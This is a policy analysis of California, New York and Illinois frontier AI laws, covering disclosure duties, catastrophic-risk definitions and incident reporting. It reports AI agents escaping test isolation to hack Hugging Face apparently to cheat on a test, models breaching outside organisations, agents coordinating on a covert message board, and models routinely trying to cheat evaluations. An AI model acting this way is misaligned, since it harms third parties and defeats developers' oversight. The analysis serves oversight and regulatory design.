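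A short compulsory list of serious near misses, like Britain's list of dangerous occurrences at work, would reduce the number of reports. An AI rule could require a report when an agent escapes its test environment or when a developer finds that a safeguard had been off for a week, and leave failed attempts to voluntary reporting. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed on where a near miss begins, or on whether the same failure in a thousand conversations is one incident or a thousand. Proposals to widen California's incident definition would have to settle both questions. Counting by cause seems best. A developer could send one report for the failure, state how many times it happened, and update the report when that number grows. This would also let the overseer see many small harms that individually fall below a threshold.

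The first report can be short. Wei and Heim suggest that a company should notify the government soon after discovering a severe AI incident and add its findings later. This also suits an open duty, because a developer that is unsure whether an event matters can send a paragraph without investigating first.

A catch-all duty is worth the burden when there are few firms, each could do great harm, and the regulator knows them well enough to answer questions about what it wants reported. Frontier AI developers fit that description better than banks do. If ten developers each sent two notices a week, the regulator would receive 1,040 a year, which a small team could read. It would struggle to read notices from thousands of companies that only use AI to answer customers' emails, and most of those companies wouldn't know what to report. A catch-all duty also works better alongside a list than in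 place of one. The list covers the events that every firm should recognise, and the catch-all duty stops a firm from staying silent about an obvious danger because the drafters forgot it. Regulators should reserve penalties under the catch-all duty for clear cases, or developers will start filing defensively, as banks do.

Company reports leave out problems that the companies don't see. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI services in the cloud in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But users rarely tell a government agency. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told the authorities. An overseer that waits for complaints on its own website will miss most of them. It would do better to require companies to accept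 complaints and pass on the serious ones, with a count of the rest.

Sampling suits activity that leaves records. AI companies already use software to flag dangerous conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that the number of alerts can burden the people who check them. An outside auditor could check a random sample of the alerts that staff dismissed. If 1% of the dismissals are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. The auditor should also sample conversations that the software did not flag, since dangers it misses never produce an alert. Checking unflagged conversations raises privacy problems, and finding anything rare would take far larger samples. These checks are probably worth doing for a few of the most capable models but hard to justify for every chatbot.

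None of these methods works well against a firm that hides something and falsifies its records. An employee can reveal what the firm hid, and a channel for employees costs little to run because few people use it. Some tips will be mistaken or malicious, so the overseer has to check them before acting. Protecting the employee's identity helps, but Wei and Heim found that people fear exposure even in anonymous systems, and that anonymity can make follow-up questions impossible. A confidential channel, in which an investigator knows the employee's name but the employer doesn't, is usually better. It should be run by a body other than the one whose failures it might expose, since regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that would make them look bad.

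Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Novichok programme, revealed it in a Moscow newspaper in 1992. The Russian authorities arrested him and charged him with revealing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. He published his warning before governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its schedules did not name Novichok agents until 2020.

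## Testing US state AI laws: which uses developers must disclose

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires AI developers to disclose how they handle a short list of very large dangers. New York and Illinois have adopted the same list. None of the three laws includes a catch-all disclosure duty, so whether a state learns about a particular use of AI depends mainly on how the law defines those dangers.

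### What developers publish or file

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26, so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning is covered, although neither step passes the threshold alone. The arms export law doesn't add purchases together this way.

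*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework.

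Only large developers have to write and publish that framework. It describes how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, reduces the risk, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

The law leaves the content of these policies to the companies. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A company could set a very high threshold for dangerous capabilities and still comply, as long as it describes the threshold and follows its own rules.

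Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning a company's use of its own model before or without public release. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They fill a gap left by the transparency report, which is due only on release, when a company may already have used a powerful model internally for months. But the law doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be, so a company that promises little testing in its framework will have little to summarise.

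The legislature removed these internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, and the summaries are confidential. The legislature also limited the law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish its basic report, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of these disclosures concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm because of how its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it. The harm must reach one of two levels:

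- death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

It must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it (theft includes theft by false pretense)
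- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information that is available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model does together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as a loss of property.

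The committee explains the list in terms of marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what earlier technologies already made possible. For example, a search engine can lead someone to papers about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model might guide that person through making such a pathogen. In the same analysis, the committee discusses job losses, biased systems and financial scams that use cloned voices, none of which the definition names explicitly. It acknowledges that some wider harms, including bias and job losses, had already happened, while experts disagreed about the danger of losing control of AI.

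The EPA's chemical list grew out of a disaster, whereas California's drafters listed dangers that had not yet caused one. That is sensible for a law meant to prevent mass deaths, but it means developers disclose least about the best-documented harms.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must report. The law doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Regular reviews brought small arms into the UN arms register, but California's reviews won't cover what developers must report on.

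### New York and Illinois

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the New York and California definitions of catastrophic risk identical, and Illinois uses the same wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York also adopted California's computing power and revenue thresholds when it amended its law.

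| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audits start in 2028 |
| Framework | Describes the developer's approach | Describes "in detail" what the developer does | Describes the developer's approach |
| Internal-use summaries go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency |
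| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The amending bill printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026) allows the new office to consider further reporting requirements if they help safety and transparency. This power may be the most useful difference, though New York has not yet had time to use it. The office must also agree before a developer can replace quarterly internal-use summaries with another schedule. It could use its rule-making power to ask how heavily a company relies on AI for its own research. A requirement to report on hiring software would be harder to justify, because any addition has to fit the Act's purpose and the legislature's findings are about catastrophic risks.

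Illinois does more to check what companies say. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and give it the unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. California's bill once required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. An Illinois auditor could discover that a developer skipped a promised test, but it would have no particular reason to look for harms that the framework never mentions, since its job is to check compliance.

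Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and many of its main duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The delay matters less because California already requires large developers to publish a framework.

Both newer laws also require large developers to file a statement that identifies their owners, offices and contacts. The statement will not show the states how people use the models.

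### Six uses under the same definition

The definition gives the same answer in all three states. This table assumes that a large frontier developer made the model.

| Use | Could it count as a catastrophic risk? | What the state would routinely learn |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Yes, if the help is expert-level | The developer's thresholds and safeguards, with a summary of its risk assessment at release |
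| Unsupervised cyberattack | Yes, if a single attack could do enough harm | The same |
| Fraud against thousands of people | Only in extreme cases | Usually nothing about the fraud |
| Companion chatbot that harms users | No | At most, the model's intended uses and restrictions |
| Screening of job applicants | No | At most, the model's intended uses and restrictions |
| Automated AI research inside the company | Only if it creates one of the listed dangers | A confidential summary of any such risk, but not how much research the AI does |

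For the first two, New York's framework should contain more detail, and from 2028 Illinois will also receive an auditor's report. Neither law adds anything significant on chatbots or hiring.

The biological weapon fits the definition best, but developers still have to judge what help counts. In a classroom exercise at MIT that the committee describes, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also suggested ways to make the pathogens and to find suppliers that might not screen orders. A developer could argue that much of this was already public. That argument would be weaker if the model worked out why a particular student's experiment had failed, because that answer would not be public. The Future of Privacy Forum considers "expert-level assistance" a relatively high standard, so a model only as helpful as a good student may fall short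 of it.

For cyberattacks, coverage depends on whether a human oversees the model. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital network without human supervision, and more than 50 patients die. A developer that can foresee such an attack has to treat it as a catastrophic risk. If a criminal directs the same model at every important step, the attack no longer meets the condition that the model act without meaningful human oversight, even if just as many patients die. A developer that prepares for the first attack will probably also protect against the second, so the gap is smaller in practice than the wording suggests. But the law doesn't define "meaningful" oversight, so it's unclear whether an attack meets the condition if the attacker checks in once a day.

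Two conditions limit the law's coverage of fraud. Theft by false pretense is covered only when the model acts without meaningful supervision, and people run most scams. The losses must also exceed $1 billion in a single incident. If each victim loses $2,000, a fraud would need more than 500,000 victims to pass that threshold, and the developer would have to count the whole campaign as one incident. The law doesn't specify whether it should. If each victim is a separate incident, the fraud can't meet the threshold, because no single loss exceeds $2,000.

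A companion chatbot can harm many people without coming close to meeting the definition. One user might become dependent on it, and another might kill himself after it encouraged him to. Those are separate incidents, so the people harmed are not counted together. Even if a faulty update harmed 100 users overnight and the developer called it a single incident, the incident would fall outside the definition, because encouraging self-harm is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. The company that runs the chatbot may also have built it on another firm's model, in which case SB 53 may not apply to that company.

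Screening job applicants is even further from being covered. A biased system may deny thousands of people a job, but it doesn't kill or injure them or damage their property. The developer may describe recruitment as an intended use in its transparency report, or prohibit it, but the state can't learn from either statement which employers use the model or whom they reject.

Automated AI research means using models to write code, run experiments and help train their successors. This use isn't itself on the list. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But it doesn't have to report how much of its research the models do or how much they speed it up. The short summary the state receives each quarter might stay the same even if a company went from occasional AI assistance to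 research run mostly by AI.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. His plan also includes baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and emergency shutdown powers. The state couldn't enforce a cap without measuring how much research the models do, so the plan would also need a new reporting duty.

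### The categories companies choose

Several companies had safety frameworks before California required them, and their lists of dangerous capabilities were also short. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, saying it would address it through usage rules and misuse investigations instead. The revised framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

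There is a case for that decision, because a dangerous biological capability can be tested before release, while the harm from persuasion depends a good deal on who uses the model and on whom. Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The committee's analysis also discusses persuasion at length and cites research in which chatbots persuaded people better than humans did, particularly when the chatbots had personal information about those people.

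SB 53 wouldn't currently stop a company from removing persuasion from its safety framework, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it. If the change was material, the company would have to publish its reasons, which outsiders could then dispute. Companies have less freedom with dangers that are in the definition. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a secondary group that it studied but did not formally track. SB 53's definition includes both kinds of weapon, so a large developer's framework now has to explain how the developer assesses them.

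Companies learn about many other harms by watching how people use their products. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Some demands exceeded $500,000. If all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of SB 53's damage threshold. A person was also directing the attack. The same report covered a romance-scam service with more than 10,000 monthly users. OpenAI's June 2025 report on misuse included covert political influence campaigns and fraudulent job applications.

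OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that an estimated 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused their distress or answered badly, but a health department would want to know it. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish it.

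These reports are valuable, and companies deserve some credit for them, but a company chooses which cases to describe and can stop publishing at any time. As with pilots' voluntary reports, the cases can't show how common a problem is.

### Do other laws cover the rest?

Supporters of a narrow frontier law can reply that California has other laws for other harms. This is partly right. An emergency office is poorly suited to judge hiring software, and many hiring tools don't use frontier models. But the reply holds only if someone else receives the information, and the two examples differ on this.

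National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) lists California's Companion Chatbots Act, along with SB 53, among the laws that took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, the act requires companies that run companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

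This law covers part of what SB 53 misses. It applies to the company that runs the chatbot, whatever the size of the underlying model. But the number of referrals measures only how often the chatbot detected a problem, so a low total could mean healthy users or poor detection. The annual report also leaves out emotional dependence and delusions that don't involve suicide. Adding a count of serious complaints would help the state tell a safe product from one that fails to detect problems.

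More laws cover AI in hiring, but they require less reporting. California's civil rights rules cover discrimination by automated systems and, since October 2025, have required employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Illinois requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring. These rules help applicants who suspect bias and sue, but most rejected applicants never learn why they were rejected, and neither state's rules require employers to report regularly to the state on how the systems treat applicants.

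New York City goes further and requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 that had posted an audit. Some of the others were probably outside the rule, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide whether their own tools meet that test, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

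Other laws can also become weaker after a frontier law has relied on them. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that covered decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued, it replaced that law with a narrower one based mainly on notice. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes EPIC as saying that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". A legislature that leaves hiring out of one law because another covers it should periodically check that the other law still does.

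The reply is weakest for fraud. Fraud is a crime everywhere, but police usually hear about it from victims, who may not know they dealt with an AI or which company made it. The developer can sometimes see the whole campaign in its records. A modest addition to the three laws would require large developers to report, twice a year, how many accounts they closed for fraud, extortion and similar misuse, with a rough estimate of the number of victims if they have one. Developers wouldn't need to decide whether 5,000 thefts are one incident, and a single fraud wouldn't have to reach $1 billion to appear in the figures.

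Such a duty might face a constitutional challenge. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law unlawfully compels it to speak. The trial court refused to suspend the law, and the case is now before an appeals court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Requiring a count of closed accounts would probably be easier to defend than requiring a framework that explains a company's views on catastrophic risk, because the count is purely factual.

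## Testing US state AI laws: which incidents developers must report

California, New York and Illinois also require developers to report certain events, which their laws call critical safety incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. It was the first known cyberattack that AI systems, at least one of them not yet released to the public, carried out on their own. California's position was that OpenAI did not have to report it.

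### Four kinds of incident

The text of SB 53 in AGORA defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, changes them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who has them can run the model.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
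- "Loss of control of a frontier model" causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to bring out such deception, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three categories apply only after harm has happened. For stolen weights and loss of control, one injured person is enough, but property damage doesn't count, however large. It counts only when a catastrophic risk comes true, which seems to mean more than $1 billion in a single incident. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer. A developer would also not have to tell the state that a foreign government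 had stolen the weights of the world's most capable model until someone was hurt.

Only the provision on deception covers near misses. It requires evidence of increased danger rather than an injury, but it applies only when a model deceives its own developer. A model that lies to a user, or to the owner of a computer it is attacking, doesn't meet the definition.

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

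Members of the public can also report incidents, although the office doesn't have to review their reports. Hugging Face could have reported the attack this way, but it would have had to explain why the attack qualified, perhaps without knowing whose model was responsible.

The public can't obtain these reports under California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the office must also give the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary. The office may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require them to report to California. The state would then depend on the federal government to share what it learned.

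New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, according to the Institute for Law and AI analysis *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Only California's law was in force in July 2026, but from January 2027 a similar attack would raise the same doubts in all three states.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased OpenAI model. They were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills in isolation, but they attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test, apparently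 to get information that would help them cheat.

The provision on weights doesn't cover this incident, because the agents attacked another company's systems and injured nobody. Even if they had also copied an OpenAI model's weights, OpenAI would not have had to report that without an injury.

The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which matches the definition of catastrophic risk quite well. But Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, so the attack fell far below the law's thresholds for casualties and damage.

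SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". Most people would probably say that OpenAI had lost control of agents that were attacking another company without its knowledge. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the task it had set them. The dispute makes no difference here because nobody was injured.

Arnold and Llerena divide the remaining issue, deception, into three questions. The first is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They used stolen information to try to complete their developer's test, which looks like deception. But they may just have used every available means to finish the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether they had tried to hide what they did.

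Evidence published in August makes deception more likely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. In *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) call this cooperation "covert". But agents might use an unmonitored channel without intending to hide anything, so the messages don't settle whether these agents were deceptive.

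The exemption for tests probably doesn't apply, because it covers only behaviour the test was designed to bring out. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a controlled setting and did not plan for them to attack a real company or deceive their developer.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes it potentially more harmful, and that this attack was far from causing mass injury or enormous damage. But the law names unsupervised cyberattacks as a source of catastrophic risk, and these models carried one out against a real company, which is much stronger evidence of danger than a higher test score.

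However, the law doesn't specify the baseline for measuring the increase in risk. A developer that already considered its model very dangerous could argue that the attack only confirmed its assessment and didn't increase the risk, an argument that would be harder to make for a developer that had underestimated its model. If regulators accepted this argument, the law would require less reporting about the models that developers consider most dangerous.

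Arnold and Llerena conclude that the answer to whether the law required a report is arguably "no". The state took the same view, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Both readings are defensible, although a lawyer could make a respectable case for the opposite one. (The EU AI Act defines its serious incidents differently, so European law might give another answer.)

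Finding out whether a model deceived its developer, or showed that a catastrophe had become more likely, takes an investigation. A report is supposed to give the state a reason to investigate, but under SB 53 the developer has to know the answer before it owes a report. On a narrow reading, the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer recognises the event as a critical safety incident, much like the deadline in European aviation.

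If OpenAI had accepted on 20 July that the attack qualified, its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. OpenAI would not have had to explain in the report how it detected the attack, how long detection took, whether there had been earlier warning signs or whether any of the harm was continuing. Arnold and Llerena list all of these among the questions the company's announcement left open.

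### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic made a similar announcement on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest tests, though Anthropic may not have known about the breaches for all of that time.

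If nobody was injured and the losses were well below $1 billion, only the provision on deception could apply, and it fits these breaches even less well than it fits the attack on Hugging Face. The provision requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. If a control is missing because staff set up a test wrongly, the model can cause a breach without deceiving anyone. A developer with weak safeguards may therefore have less to report than one with strong safeguards, because its models have fewer controls to subvert.

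Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a developer is covered. That depends on how much computing power went into its models, which the transparency report doesn't have to state. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers. Anthropic's models had probably passed the threshold by July, but a victim of one of the breaches could not have checked this.

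AI agents have also attacked governments and banks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). An intrusion into a government website can expose the private records of thousands of people without injuring any of them. SB 53 counts intangible property, so a court might put a value on the stolen records, but that value would have to exceed $1 billion. A government might also cause hardship by taking its services offline for a week, but that would count only if it led to serious injuries or very large losses.

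### How the harm requirement got into the bill

The legislature considered a much wider definition in 2025. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version of SB 53 that would have required reports of several kinds of near miss. The main differences from the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September are these:

| | Bill in July 2025 | Enacted law |
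|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | Reportable without any harm | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable if it happened outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 people or $1 billion, in one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident |
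| Models covered | All of a large developer's foundation models | Frontier models only |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |

Some changes broadened the law. The number of casualties that counts as catastrophic fell from 100 to 50, and developers with low revenue now have to report incidents. But the changes also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the definition, which would have let a developer count thousands of small thefts in the same fraud together toward the $1 billion threshold.

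The July wording would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had lost control of its agents, damage to money or property was enough, and Hugging Face had to spend money responding to the break-in. OpenAI might have disputed that it had lost control, but it would then also have had to argue that its agents had not deceived it, and it could not have relied on the condition about catastrophic risk.

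By September, amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee said the changes included limiting some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm", but it did not explain which objection led to which change. Anthropic supported the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended.

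Reasonable arguments support some kind of limit. Under the July wording, an employee who opened a file of weights without permission might have caused a reportable incident, even if nothing left the company. AI models also often misbehave in small ways. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If each attempt counted as deception, the office would receive a great many reports of minor incidents.

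Drafters can leave out such cases without limiting reports to incidents that cause injury, though. The law could exclude unauthorised access that the developer stops before anyone copies or changes the weights. For deception, it could require a report only when the model gains access to something its developer had placed off limits. A developer can determine whether these events happened more easily than how much the risk of a catastrophe has grown.

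The harm requirement also fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The legislature explains in SB 53's opening findings that timely reports should help the government respond when models develop capabilities that may threaten the public, but an injury is a late sign of such a capability. Newsom made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

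State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Pho reports that after the July attack, Wiener argued that Newsom should have accepted the original, SB 1047. That bill would have required outside safety audits and the ability to shut models down, and made developers more clearly liable for harm.

### Proposals to widen the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after admitting that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The company had lobbied against the law the year before. It now said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

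A monitoring requirement would fill a gap in SB 53, which gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. A developer that doesn't monitor for incidents will discover few of them. But monitoring is expensive. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its own new safeguards, and Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, warned that competitors might find such costs harder to absorb. OpenAI may well benefit from that, but this doesn't make the proposal bad. The legislature could limit the requirement to large frontier developers, which can better afford it.

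On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. He asked them how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. He had also raised the possibility of a special session of the legislature.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published its own advice on 10 November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, treats SB 53 as a first step. It says California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it calls how to sort incident reports an important early choice. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. One now works at Anthropic, an adviser works at OpenAI, and another has joined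 the Office of Emergency Services, which has to sort the reports.

The state's own recommendations are in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from the emergency office and outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates it to 16 November and notes that it has no legal force without legislation. Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. Jefferson Public Radio lists several proposals that bear on reporting:

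- Developers would have to report a wider range of safety incidents.
- They would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident.
- They would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- Contractors and former employees would get whistleblower protection.

Disclosing computing power would give the state a figure for automated AI research, a figure that SB 53 doesn't require in quarterly summaries. The fourth proposal does more than restore the whistleblower protections for contractors that the legislature removed from the bill in 2025.

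The shorter deadline would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and told the public on the 21st, well within 48 hours. The problem was that the event didn't clearly fit any category. A faster deadline could make classification worse, because a company with two days to decide may conclude that an unclear event is not critical. Like Wei and Heim, Arnold and Llerena would accept a brief initial notice. They would also allow more time for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, and keep the fastest deadlines for the few that need an urgent response.

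The wording of the wider category will matter more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the plan would extend disclosure to loss-of-control cases such as the Hugging Face attack. If the legislature deletes the injury requirement but leaves "loss of control" undefined, a developer can still argue that its agents were carrying out their task. Arnold and Llerena think that loss of control and deception should each be enough to require a report, but that the law should also cover unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in dangerous fields, and failures of safety or security.

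Drafters could start by requiring developers to report an observable event, such as a model gaining access to a computer system outside the test without the owner's permission. The Hugging Face attack and the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed would all qualify, whether or not the models deceived anyone or the test was set up correctly. Theft of model weights would need its own category. Because there are so few frontier developers, the extra reports would probably be manageable.

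This trigger would still miss dangerous behaviour that stays inside the company, such as a model secretly sabotaging the research it is helping with, so there is good reason to keep the provision on deception and drop its condition about catastrophic risk. The emergency office could also have the power to add categories by regulation, as Arnold and Llerena recommend. With that power, it could have required reports of unauthorised access within months of the July attack, without waiting for a new legislature.

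As of late November 2026, there was no bill, though legislators can introduce new ones from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting". Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Newsom had not called a special session by 19 November, and that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits, was still urging him that day to call one or use his existing powers. Wiener, who has won a seat in Congress, plans to propose AI safety legislation there.

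### The attorney general's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of failing to secure and monitor its tests, which he argues created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. Neither claim depends on whether the attack was a critical safety incident. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found, and that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it.

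Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they reached Hugging Face. If he is right, there was an earlier near miss that a wider law could have brought to the state's attention. But a reporting duty that starts at discovery covers only the signs OpenAI noticed. The court has not yet decided any of this.

A lawsuit can uncover much more than SB 53's short report, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. But lawsuits are slow, and an attorney general can sue only over events he has heard of, so they are a poor replacement for a reporting law. Bonta called the attack "one of 80 known incidents". If the best known of them fell below the reporting threshold, most of the others probably did too. The emergency office's first annual summary could therefore contain no incidents.

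### Would people find out anyway?

A sceptic could point out that all these events became public without a legal duty to report them. Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI identified itself five days later. Anthropic published its own breaches. The public also learned more from these announcements than it would have from reports under SB 53, which the state keeps confidential. Independent researchers could then ask useful questions about what had happened, and Arnold and Llerena call the researchers' analysis invaluable.

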